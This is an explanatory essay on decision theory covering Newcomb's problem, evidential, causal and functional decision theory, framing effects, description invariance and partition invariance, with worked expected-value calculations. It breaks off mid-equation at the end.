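# Whether a self-modelling agent's choices stay the same when its options are redescribed

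## Reflective agents, options and Newcomb's problem

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose and how they ought to choose. Its normative branch concerns which options an agent should prefer, given its beliefs and desires. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act. It is usually a person, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) notes, but the mathematics also allows it to be a program.

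In most textbook problems, the agent can ignore itself. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs little more than a weather forecast. But when a problem contains predictions or copies of the agent, the agent has to think about itself as well. A reflective agent has a model of itself, including how it decides, which it can use to predict and judge its own choices. It can describe what it is doing in several ways. It can see itself as picking an act or a rule that covers many acts, as betting on what is in a box or on how good a predictor is, and as one person or one run of a procedure that someone else has also run. Should its choice stay the same when the description changes? Some philosophers require that equivalent descriptions of the same options get the same evaluation, which they call description invariance. Newcomb's problem makes this requirement harder to meet than most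 cases do.

### Options, states and outcomes

An option is something the agent can choose. A state is a way the world might be that affects the result. The states the agent considers must form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them holds. An option and a state together determine an outcome. For example, if the agent takes an umbrella and it rains, the outcome is a dry walk with something to carry.

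An agent's credences are its degrees of belief, expressed as probabilities. Its utilities measure how much it wants each outcome, and a ranking of outcomes isn't enough to determine them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. With 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok would have utility 4. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, but the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are not. An option's expected utility is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, each weighted by the agent's credence in the corresponding state.

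An example in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows why it matters which credence is used. A student is deciding whether to study for an exam, and she lists two states, pass and fail. Passing is worth 1 to her if she has studied and 5 if she hasn't, since she also had fun. Failing is worth −8 if she has studied and −2 if she hasn't. Not studying is better in both states. An option that is better in every state dominates, and the principle of dominance is the rule that an agent should choose it, so the student decides not to study.

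Something has clearly gone wrong, because the student is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she doesn't. If we weight each option's outcomes by the probabilities for that option, studying has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

Dominance reasoning, then, needs states that are independent of the options, and "independent" has two readings. On the evidential reading, supposing that the agent takes a given option must not change the credence in the state. On the causal reading, the option must not influence the state. The student's list fails on both readings, so her mistake is easy to spot. According to the textbook, the choice between these readings divides evidential decision theory (EDT) from causal decision theory (CDT). A case that sets the two theories against each other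 needs an option that is a strong sign of a good state but does nothing to bring it about.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented such a case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor examined the agent earlier and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would one-box. Nobody can change the contents now. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent knows all of this.

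| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) spells out conditions that other writers tend to leave implicit, including that the predictor is right equally often about people who take one box and people who take two. An overall accuracy of 99% doesn't guarantee this. If 99 in every 100 people take both boxes, a predictor that forecasts two-boxing for everyone is right 99% of the time but wrong about every one-boxer, so taking one box would be no sign of a million dollars.

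Neal also assumes that the participants care only about the money, in proportion to the amount, and that they play only once, so they have no reason to build a reputation for later rounds. Dollars can therefore stand in for utility.

EDT goes back to a formula that Richard Jeffrey published in 1965 and that Armendt restates. For each state, ask how likely it is on the supposition that the agent takes the option, and weight the outcome by that:

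V(A) = Σ Cr(S | A) × u(A & S)

Here A is the option, S runs over the states, u is the utility of an outcome, Σ means "add up over all the states", and Cr(S | A) is the agent's credence in S given A. In Newcomb's problem:

V(one-boxing) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two-boxing) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An agent who follows EDT takes one box, because under EDT that option has a much higher expected value than taking both. In effect, the agent picks the option it would most like to learn it had taken.

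CDT uses weights that stay put when the option changes. In the version that David Lewis gave in 1981, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets beside several rivals, each state K is a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and don't depend causally on what it does now:

U(A) = Σ Cr(K) × u(A & K)

Only two such states matter here, a full box and an empty one, because the choice does not affect which one holds. The agent has credence p that the box is full.

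U(one-boxing) = p × $1,000,000

U(two-boxing) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead whatever p is. The agent doesn't even need to form an opinion about the box.

A less accurate predictor would cause the same problem. With accuracy R, one-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever R × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000, which is true once R passes 0.5005. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, but Neal thinks many people would still take one. For a near-certain predictor, Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) gives Nozick's count of the first 148 letters from *Scientific American* readers: 89 were for one box and 37 for both, 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five proposed to cheat, and four held that no such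 predictor could exist.

The simple case for one-boxing is that the only aim is to get money, and nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million, while nearly everyone who takes two leaves with a thousand. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a good reply on behalf of two-boxers: people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying a business-class ticket is no way to get rich. The textbook also imagines a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and can signal which choice would pay more. She will signal "both" whether the box is full or empty. The agent knows this in advance, and so has no reason to wait for the signal before taking both boxes. The one-boxer can answer that agents who act on this advice are the ones who find the box empty. The two-boxer agrees, but says that those agents were unlucky in the options they were offered and did not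 choose badly among them.

### What a new description can change

Both sides accept the story in Newcomb's problem, but the decision table is open to dispute, because the agent (or the philosopher) has to decide what goes in it and could decide differently at several points.

The states in Newcomb's problem can be defined by whether the predictor was right instead of whether the opaque box is full. If the predictor was right, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. If it was wrong, one-boxing pays nothing and two-boxing pays $1,001,000. Nozick set out the tables for both descriptions in the piece that Gardner printed. In this second table, neither option is better in both states, so the dominance argument doesn't apply, even though the boxes and the money are unchanged. The options can be relabelled just as easily, from "take the opaque box" to "leave $1,000 on the table".

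The agent's options can also be dispositions instead of single acts. Suppose the agent hears about the game the day before the predictor examines it and can train itself into a firm habit of one-boxing. That habit would have a causal effect on the prediction, so an agent who follows CDT has good reason to acquire it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on CDT accepts that cultivating the disposition may be rational even though the act it leads to is not. This sounds like a contradiction only if the disposition and the act are the same option under two names. A defender of CDT will say that they are different options, open at different times, but a critic will question why the agent should have to learn about the game a day early to do well.

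Finally, the agent can redescribe itself. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare the agent and the predictor's model of it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7,336 when asked for 6,288 + 1,048, though no signal passes between them. An agent may think of itself as a person in a room who can take one box or two. It may also think of itself as a procedure that the predictor has, in effect, already worked through, and then it is odd to hold the prediction fixed while imagining different choices. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) attributes the poor earnings of CDT agents to their causal model of the problem, which leaves out their own decision function.

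### How the agent's view of itself enters the sum

The calculation for CDT left p open. A reflective agent can fill it in, and it does so partly by predicting itself. Let q be its credence that it will one-box. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time either way,

p = 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q) = 0.01 + 0.98q

An agent that is completely undecided has q = 0.5 and so p = 0.5, which makes one-boxing worth $500,000 and two-boxing worth $501,000 by the causal formula. If it notices that it is leaning towards one-boxing, with q = 0.9, the values rise to $892,000 and $893,000. If it then works through the dominance argument and becomes sure that it will take both boxes, q falls to 0 and the values fall to $10,000 and $11,000. Two-boxing is now worth $490,000 less than when the agent was undecided, only because the agent has learned something about itself. The ranking stays the same throughout in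 Newcomb's problem because p multiplies the million in both calculations, but it may change with other payoffs.

EDT has a different difficulty with self-knowledge. The conditional credence Cr(S | A) = Cr(S & A) / Cr(A) is undefined when Cr(A) is zero, so an agent already certain it will two-box cannot assign one-boxing an evidential value. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude options with probability zero, and they note that EDT supports one-boxing only for agents that have not already ruled it out. It seems perverse that an agent could lose the option EDT would otherwise rank higher just by being certain it won't take it.

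An agent's knowledge of itself can also stop a case from being a genuine Newcomb problem. Neal borrows a vignette from Viger, Hefer and Viger in which a predictor with a 99% record asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all philosophy graduate students take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. Taking one box would no longer be good news for her, and she should not put 0.99 into the formula. Neal therefore requires that, in a genuine Newcomb problem, nothing the participants know about themselves should change how reliable they think the prediction is, given their choice. People can plausibly meet this condition because they mostly know little about how they reason, but it would presumably be much harder to meet for an agent that could inspect its own workings and knew how the predictor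 used them.

### Four things the agent may not know

In those calculations the agent was unsure only of its choice. A reflective agent can also be unsure of other things about itself, and these kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse.

- What will it choose? This is ordinary self-prediction, the q of the last few paragraphs, and deliberation normally settles it.
- What does its code output? If the agent is a program, the answer follows from the code and the input, and it may have both in front of it. It still may not know the answer until it has done the computation. Uncertainty of this kind, about what follows from things one already knows, is logical uncertainty. Mathematicians live with it: Yudkowsky and Soares point to the twin prime conjecture, which people reason about quite comfortably although either it or its negation is likely a contradiction.
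- Which procedure does it run? This is a factual question about the agent's makeup, and its own opinions may be a poor guide. Someone can defend CDT in print and still reach for one box when the money is real. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, keeps the matter separate in his formal model, with one variable for the decision theory an agent follows and another for the agent's subjective picture of the reality it belongs to.
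- Which theory is right? No amount of reading its own code will tell the agent this, because the question is about how it ought to choose. Nor can it defer to the experts. Neal counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus and then defends CDT, while Yudkowsky and Soares reject both CDT and EDT.

The answers to some of these questions affect the answers to others. An agent that knows it runs EDT, and can do the arithmetic above, should expect to take one box, so q is near 1 and its credence in a full box is near 0.99. An agent that is merely 80% confident that EDT is correct can't draw the same conclusion, because the theory it finds persuasive may not be the one it was built to run.

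## When two descriptions name the same option

Most formal theories of choice assume description invariance without listing it as an axiom. If a theory treats an option as a set of outcomes with probabilities, the option's wording does not affect the calculation. Tversky and Kahneman made the assumption explicit in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) and thought that no theory of rational choice could do without it.

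Logicians have a similar idea, extensionality. A sentence is extensional if replacing a name in it with another name for the same thing never changes whether it is true. If Cicero was born in Arpinum, then so was Tully, because they are the same man. In *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics* (1981), the economist Kenneth Arrow applied this idea to choice, saying that what an agent chooses should depend on the set of things it can have and not on how that set is described. If a shopper's income and every price double, the shopper can afford exactly the same baskets as before, so economists conclude that the shopper will buy the same one.

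Arrow doubted that people choose like this. He cited a study, unpublished at the time, in which physicians compared surgery with radiation therapy for cancer. Surgery was preferred by 84% of those who saw the probabilities of surviving, but by only 50% of those who saw the probabilities of dying. The two sets of figures give the same information, since the probability of dying is 1 minus the probability of surviving.

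### The disease experiment

The most famous violation comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia answered short questionnaires in class. They had to imagine that the United States was preparing for "an unusual Asian disease" expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs for fighting it. One group read about lives saved and another about lives lost.

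| | Sure program | Risky program |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | A: "200 people will be saved" | B: 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody |
| Chose it | 72% | 28% |
| Lives lost (155 students) | C: "400 people will die" | D: 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die |
| Chose it | 22% | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so A and C appear to be the same program, as do B and D. Support for the sure program still fell by 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman explain this by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each extra life matters less than the one before. Saving 200 people for certain then seems better than a one-third chance of saving 600, while losing 400 for certain seems worse than a two-thirds chance of losing 600. The new wording moves the reference point from everyone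 dying to everyone living.

*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (2023) calls the framing effect reliable and counts hundreds of papers that report it, though the effect is often smaller than it was in 1981. In *Online panels in social science research* (2019), support for the sure program fell from 73.7% under one description to 41.0% under the other among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and from 63.7% to 37.1% among attentive members of another panel. Having seen the problem before made no detectable difference.

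Concluding that these participants were irrational requires four assumptions beyond the arithmetic, all of them open to challenge. The two wordings must be equivalent as the participants understood them, and the participants must know that they are. The participants must also have a settled ranking of the programs and be unable to learn anything from the experimenter's choice of words.

### Do people take the wordings to be equivalent?

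The psychologist David Mandel suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". If they also read "400 people will die" as "at least 400", then program A really is better than program C. Anton Kühberger noticed that A leaves the fate of the other 400 people unstated, and in his 1995 experiments the framing effect disappeared when he stated it.

Neither suggestion has held up very well. In response to Mandel, Simmons and Nelson (2013) replicated the experiment in *"Exactly"* and found that the effect was robust to precise wording. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) reports the finding in its title, contrary to Kühberger's result. Similar reversals occur with money, where the "at least" reading is hard to believe. In one problem from Tversky and Kahneman's 1986 paper, some people imagined being $300 richer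 and chose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing. Others imagined being $500 richer and chose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. Both groups were choosing between $400 for certain and an even chance of $500 or $300, but 72% of the first group took the sure option, compared with 36% of the second.

People may still fail to notice that two descriptions are equivalent. Fisher (2023), in *Description invariance*, imagines a history student who admires Cicero's speeches and is unimpressed by Tully's, without realising that Cicero and Tully are the same man. The student is missing a fact, but his evaluations are coherent. A program that has not yet proved two of its options equivalent is in much the same position.

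Not knowing that two descriptions name the same thing doesn't always excuse evaluating it differently, though. Fisher's other example is a customer who tries on a yellow dress without knowing that Givenchy made it. A shop assistant asks her to rate the fit, calling the dress either "the yellow one" or "the Givenchy one". If she would rate the fit higher for "the Givenchy one", she has no excuse, because she has already felt how the dress fits and the designer's name adds nothing to that. So Fisher lets an agent evaluate one thing in two ways only if it thinks the descriptions might apply to different things, and only if the possible difference would matter to what it is evaluating. The student meets both conditions, but the customer fails the second.

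Tversky and Kahneman proposed letting people decide for themselves whether two versions are the same problem. If they would regard the versions as the same on reflection, they should choose the same way in both, even before reflecting. Fisher objects that people who see both versions side by side may interpret them differently from people who see only one. For example, "at least 200" could be a natural reading of one version alone but not when people see both.

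People are also less troubled by their own inconsistency than Tversky and Kahneman supposed. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, cite experiments by Deborah Frisch in which only 69% and 47% of the people who had switched agreed afterwards that they should have treated the two versions alike. In their own experiment, each participant answered both versions of a modified disease problem, and about 20% switched. The experimenters then told everyone that the versions differed only in how the outcomes were framed. Participants rated treating them differently at 0.4 on average, on a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable). These figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question. Arguments for and against invariance barely changed these ratings.

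These results weaken one argument for calling framing effects irrational, which was that the people who show them wish they didn't. The number of people who accept the principle doesn't settle whether it is correct, though, since people can be wrong about what consistency requires.

### What a listener can learn from the wording

Two logically equivalent descriptions may still give a listener different evidence. People tend to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full and "half full" if it used to be empty. A listener who knows this can learn something about the glass's history, even though the phrase literally describes only its present contents. McKenzie and colleagues therefore distinguish logical equivalence from information equivalence, which also requires that the choice of description reveal nothing relevant to the decision.

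A patient's doctor might say that 85% of people survive a new treatment or that 15% die. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors mention survival 80% of the time when a treatment is better than the usual one, and 40% of the time when it is worse. A patient who starts out undecided between those two possibilities, and hears about survival, should have a credence of

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 2/3

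that the new treatment is better. If the doctor mentions deaths, the same calculation gives 1/4. The survival rate is identical in both cases, but the patient has also learned which words the doctor chose, and it would be irrational to throw that away.

There is good evidence that listeners make inferences like this and that these inferences can produce a framing effect. In one study, people valued a basketball player more highly when told he "made 40% of shots" than when told he "missed 60% of shots". Others heard one of these descriptions and estimated how well a typical player shoots, and their estimates were lower if they had heard about shots made. Each member of a third group then received one of these estimates along with the player's full record of 40% made and 60% missed. They had no one-sided description to react to, but they still valued the player more highly when their estimate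 came from someone who had heard about shots made. The effect was much weaker among people who knew a lot about basketball, who presumably had less need to guess what was typical.

None of this counts against description invariance. The patient evaluates the treatment differently because she has different evidence about it. Fisher accounts for this in the principle by also allowing evaluations to differ if the agent thinks the circumstances might differ in a way that matters, such as whether 40% is good by the standards of the league. Fisher therefore doesn't have to decide whether being better than average is part of a player's performance or a fact about the other players.

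It is much less clear that the information account explains the disease experiment. Each version uses the same wording for both programs, so a participant would have to infer something from "saved" that favours the sure program over the risky one. McKenzie and colleagues, who defend the account for simpler cases, concede that nobody has established such an inference.

### Preferences with gaps

Even if the participants understand everything and learn nothing from the wording, switching shows that one of their choices was bad only if they had a definite preference to begin with. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If it is exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to either option makes it prefer that option. McKenzie and colleagues argue that real values are often too vague for preferences to be complete. For example, someone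 who values a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 may have no preference between the hat and $15, and still have none if the offer rises to $16.

If a person considers neither disease program better, it seems she can pick the sure one today and the risky one tomorrow without ever choosing an option she considers worse. But her lack of a preference doesn't explain why people so often switch in the same direction. Explaining that still requires something like Tversky and Kahneman's account of gains and losses.

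Some gaps come from conflicts between values. In Sartre's example, a student is torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying to look after his mother. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that rational people facing such conflicts need to be able to frame the problem in several ways and think critically about how the framings differ. If the conflict remains unresolved, different frames may reasonably lead to different choices. Bermúdez applies this to self-control, fairness and cooperation but, as McKenzie and colleagues note, doesn't use it to explain simple cases like the disease problem. Fisher sees less need to restrict description invariance. She argues that many apparent violations disappear once the principle is stated properly, so there is little reason to weaken it just to fit human behaviour, though she accepts that Bermúdez has other arguments.

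Gaps can excuse only so much, because two choices that are harmless separately can be bad together. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 problems, 150 people made two choices at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite combination, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so is $10 better whatever happens. When 86 people chose between the combined gambles, all of them took the better one.

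McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistent choices can combine like this, but doubt that it happens often outside the laboratory. Even if they are right about people, an agent that makes many linked choices has a reason to add them up before evaluating them.

### If outcomes can be split at will

An agent accused of inconsistency can always reply that the outcomes were different. A participant in the disease experiment could say that "200 saved" and "400 dead" are different outcomes and that she prefers one to the other. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could say that getting A instead of B is not the same as getting A instead of C. If every such reply is acceptable, no pattern of choices can break any rule of decision theory. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, trace this worry to several decision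 theorists of the 1960s and 1970s, including Tversky.

We can't ban all such replies, because some are obviously right. In an example from Amartya Sen, a guest takes the medium slice of cake when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small slice when offered only the small and the medium. This breaks the standard consistency condition that an option chosen from a set should also be chosen from any subset that contains it. But the guest is being polite and never takes the biggest slice. Taking the medium slice is modest in the first case and greedy in the second, so it is reasonable to treat these as different outcomes.

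The philosopher John Broome proposed telling the good replies from the bad ones by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. The guest's reply passes because politeness gives her a reason to care whether her slice is the biggest. The disease participant's reply fails because the same number of people live and die under either wording, and the wording itself gives her no reason to prefer one result.

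Baccelli and Mongin point out that "rational" can mean two things. It may mean only that the preference fits with the agent's other desires, whatever they are. In that case someone who cares about wording would pass, and the rule hardly restricts anything. Or it may mean that the desire itself is justified, but then decision theorists have to judge what is worth wanting, which most of them try to avoid. James Dreier also objected that an agent may not have a preference even if it would be justified. A guest who has never thought about manners can't use them to excuse an inconsistent choice. An alternative rule is to separate outcomes only when the agent actually prefers one to the other. Baccelli and Mongin like this rule better, but an agent's actual preferences are often hard to find out.

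The Allais paradox shows how much a redescription has to accomplish. One ball is drawn from an urn of 100 numbered balls. The agent chooses once between the first two lotteries and once between the last two. The prizes are in millions of francs.

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Risky 1 | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Safe 2 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Risky 2 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

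The economist Maurice Allais thought it reasonable to choose Safe 1, which guarantees a fortune, and then Risky 2, since the chances of winning nothing are almost equal in the second pair. But no assignment of utilities fits both choices. Safe 1 has the higher expected utility if

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) + 0.89 u(100)

Subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0)

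For the second pair, subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves the same condition for preferring Safe 2. The last column is the same for both lotteries in each pair, so it cancels. Under Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, changing a result that two options share in some states should not change the preference between them.

A defender of both the principle and Allais's choices may say that the zeros are different. An agent who picks Risky 1 and draws ball 11 will regret giving up a certain fortune, while one who picks Risky 2 was probably going to win nothing anyway. If we relabel the first zero "nothing, with regret", the two pairs no longer differ only in their common results, so the sure-thing principle no longer applies. Broome's rule would presumably allow this relabelling, since it seems rational to want to avoid regret.

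Baccelli and Mongin reply that the relabelling is incomplete, because an agent who picks Safe 1 and draws ball 5 will regret missing 500 million, and the table should include that regret too. Suppose we measure regret as the gap between the utility the agent gets and the best it could have got with the same ball. In both pairs, the safe lottery then has a possible regret of u(500) − u(100) on balls 1–10, and the risky one has a possible regret of u(100) − u(0) on ball 11. There is no regret on the other balls. An agent that minimises its greatest possible regret will therefore choose both safe lotteries or both risky ones, which is not what Allais chose.

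Disappointment, which compares a result with what the same lottery could have paid, does better. Risky 1 pays 139 million on average and Risky 2 pays 50 million, so winning nothing is a bigger letdown in Risky 1. Baccelli and Mongin say that an agent who looks only at the worst result of each lottery will therefore make Allais's choices. This isn't quite right by their own figures. Safe 2 can fall at most 11 million short of its average and Risky 2 can fall 50 million short, so the agent would choose Safe 2. Weighting the results by their probabilities fixes the problem. Suppose the utilities of 0, 100 and 500 million are 0, 100 and 465, and the agent loses one unit for every million by which the result falls short of the lottery's average. Safe 1 then beats Risky 1 by 100 to 99.4, and Risky 2 beats Safe 2 by 1.5 to 1.21.

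Disappointment can explain Allais's choices, but then the value of drawing ball 11 depends on what the other balls would have paid, which the sure-thing principle was supposed to rule out. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that redescribing the options does not easily resolve this conflict, so one has to defend either the principle or the preferences that violate it.

### A test for mere redescription

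These arguments suggest a way to check whether a new description should leave an agent's evaluations alone.

1. Write both versions out in full, in the same neutral terms, with what each option leads to in each case. Tversky and Kahneman call this a canonical representation. If the results don't match, the options are different.
2. Check whether the agent knows that they match. If it doesn't, its evaluations may differ, but only because of a difference that it thinks is possible and that would matter.
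3. Imagine that a coin toss had picked the description and that the agent knew this. If its evaluations would then agree, it was responding to information about the speaker, which belongs in its credences.
4. If someone defends the agent by splitting an outcome in two, ask whether the agent really cares about the difference and has reason to. Then enter the difference everywhere it occurs, as with regret on balls 1–10.

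If the evaluations still differ after all this, the agent has violated description invariance. A change in choice alone is weaker evidence, because the agent may have had no preference between the options. One can test this by slightly improving one of them. If the agent still has no preference, it may choose either, as long as its choices together don't lead to a dominated outcome.

In Newcomb's problem, "take only the opaque box" and "leave $1,000 on the table" describe the same option, but a habit of one-boxing acquired before the prediction does not count as another description of it. A decision table that lists the box as full or empty describes the same options as one that lists the predictor as right or wrong. An agent that accepts description invariance therefore can't let the number of boxes it takes depend on which decision table it uses.

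## Whether expected value depends on how states and options are divided

The most obvious way to calculate expected value breaks this requirement. It weights each outcome by the agent's credence in the state, whichever option the agent is considering:

E(A) = Σ Cr(S) × u(A & S)

Suppose the states are a full box and an empty box. Two-boxing then comes out $1,000 ahead, as it does in CDT. Now suppose the states are that the predictor was right, with credence 0.99, and that it was wrong, with credence 0.01:

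E(one-boxing) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

E(two-boxing) = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The agent has learned nothing between the two calculations, but the rule now favours one box instead of two.

The verdicts differ because each table meets only one of the two standards of independence. When the states are the possible contents of the box, the agent's choice is evidence about the state but doesn't affect it. When the states are the predictor being right or wrong, the choice is no evidence about the state, because the predictor is 99% likely to be right whichever option the agent takes. But the choice does affect whether the predictor is right. If the box is full, taking one box makes the prediction correct and taking both makes it incorrect.

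The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal decision theory uses dominance to break the tie, and holds that dominance settles a problem if it applies to at least one accurate table. But the student who decided not to study also had an accurate table in which one option dominated, so a two-boxer has to add that the states must be causally independent of the options, which a one-boxer will dispute.

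David Lewis observed that some lists of states make the rule useless. Suppose someone cares only about staying dry, and her states are "I stay dry", worth 1, and "I get wet", worth 0. If her credence in staying dry is 0.7, taking an umbrella and leaving it at home both have an expected value of 0.7, because the rule ignores the umbrella's effect on which state occurs.

One could keep the rule and ban tables whose states depend on the agent's acts. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the best known in economics, uses this rule and requires states that are independent of acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. She would naturally list how long she might live, but that depends on whether she quits, so she has to list the ways her body might respond to smoking instead. But Savage also wanted to work out an agent's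 beliefs from its preferences. If we have to know which states the agent considers independent of its acts before we can draw the table, we have already assumed some of those beliefs.

### Weighting by conditional credences

Jeffrey's formula, which EDT uses, replaces Cr(S) with Cr(S | A) and gives the same answer for every partition. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor was right exactly when the box is full if the agent takes one box, and exactly when the box is empty if the agent takes both. The two tables therefore produce the same products in a different order.

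The general proof needs only the definition of conditional probability. Let a world w be a description detailed enough to settle everything the agent cares about. The value of an option is an average over worlds:

V(A) = Σ Cr(w | A) × u(w)

Now divide the worlds into states in any way at all. The value of taking A in state S is

V(A & S) = Σ Cr(w | A & S) × u(w)

Jeffrey's formula multiplies each of these values by Cr(S | A) and adds them up. A world in which A and S both hold therefore contributes its utility multiplied by

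Cr(S | A) × Cr(w | A & S) = [Cr(A & S) / Cr(A)] × [Cr(w) / Cr(A & S)] = Cr(w) / Cr(A) = Cr(w | A)

The state has cancelled out. Every world belongs to exactly one state, so summing over the states counts each world once and gives V(A) again. States with zero probability given A can be left out.

Even the bad list of states for the umbrella now causes no problem. If the agent is 90% confident of staying dry with an umbrella and 50% confident without one, taking the umbrella is worth 0.9 and leaving it is worth 0.5.

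Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, argues that any reasonable theory of choice must have this property, called partition invariance, although he is a causal decision theorist and rejects Jeffrey's advice about Newcomb's problem. People making real decisions can't describe every outcome finely enough to settle everything they care about, so they need a formula that still works with rough descriptions.

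A two-boxer's main objection to Jeffrey's formula is that it recommends taking one box under every partition. The formula also treats the agent's acts as propositions with probabilities, just as it treats facts about the weather, and philosophers dispute whether an agent can have credences about what it is about to choose.

Another drawback is that preferences no longer determine beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks sun and rain equally likely and values them at 1 and −1, for an average of 0. Now suppose she instead thinks sun three times as likely as rain and values them at 1 and −3. The average is still 0, since 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3) = 0. A theorem by the mathematician Ethan Bolker implies that if we adjust her other probabilities and values in the same way, all her preferences stay the same. Somebody who knew all her preferences therefore couldn't tell which of these beliefs she held. The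 Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that this may be one of the main reasons why economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory. Joyce doesn't think it is much of a problem, because a Buddhist who had extinguished every desire could still think some events unlikely. Joyce would therefore put separate requirements on beliefs rather than try to derive them from preferences.

### Choosing the right causal states

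Causal decision theorists can keep unconditional credences if they are careful about the states. Lewis does this by putting the causal facts into the states. Brian Skyrms proposed a similar theory, which separates the factors K that the agent can't influence from the factors C that it may be able to:

U(A) = Σ Cr(K) × [Σ Cr(C | K & A) × u(A & K & C)]

The inner sum runs over the C factors and the outer sum over the K factors. In the umbrella case, the K factors are rain and no rain, and the C factors are staying dry and getting wet. Suppose rain has a probability of 0.5, an umbrella keeps its owner dry in 80% of showers, staying dry is worth 1, and getting wet is worth 0. Taking the umbrella is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and leaving it is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

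It isn't enough to choose states that the agent can't influence. Suppose the states are heads and tails for a coin that someone in another building tosses while the agent is deciding about the boxes. If we value each combination of option and state by how much money the agent should expect on learning that it is true, "one box and heads" is worth $990,000 and "two boxes and heads" is worth $11,000. The figures for tails are the same, so one-boxing is now better in both states.

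Each cell of this table still averages over a full box and an empty one, using evidential weights. Lewis therefore required a partition to be "rich". *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* explains this to mean that once the option and the state are fixed, learning more about what depends on what wouldn't change the value. The partition into full and empty meets this condition, but the partition into heads and tails doesn't. Someone in the LessWrong discussion *decision theory and partition dependence* had trouble finding a case where the choice of partition changes which act comes out best, rather than only how much it is worth. The coin example is such a case if partitions don't have to be rich.

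With the restriction, CDT gives consistent advice, but the agent has to work out the relevant causal structure before it can draw an acceptable table. Joyce objects that such a theory seems to apply only to problems posed in just the right way.

### Supposing that the agent acts

In 1972 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested another approach. Instead of asking how likely a state is given that the agent takes an option, we ask how likely it is that the state would hold if the agent took it. Let p again be the credence that the opaque box is full. If the agent were to take one box, the predictor would have been right only if the box is full, so the probability of that is p. If the agent were to take both, the predictor would have been right only if the box is empty, which has probability 1 − p. The table with right and wrong as the states now gives

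U(one-boxing) = p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0

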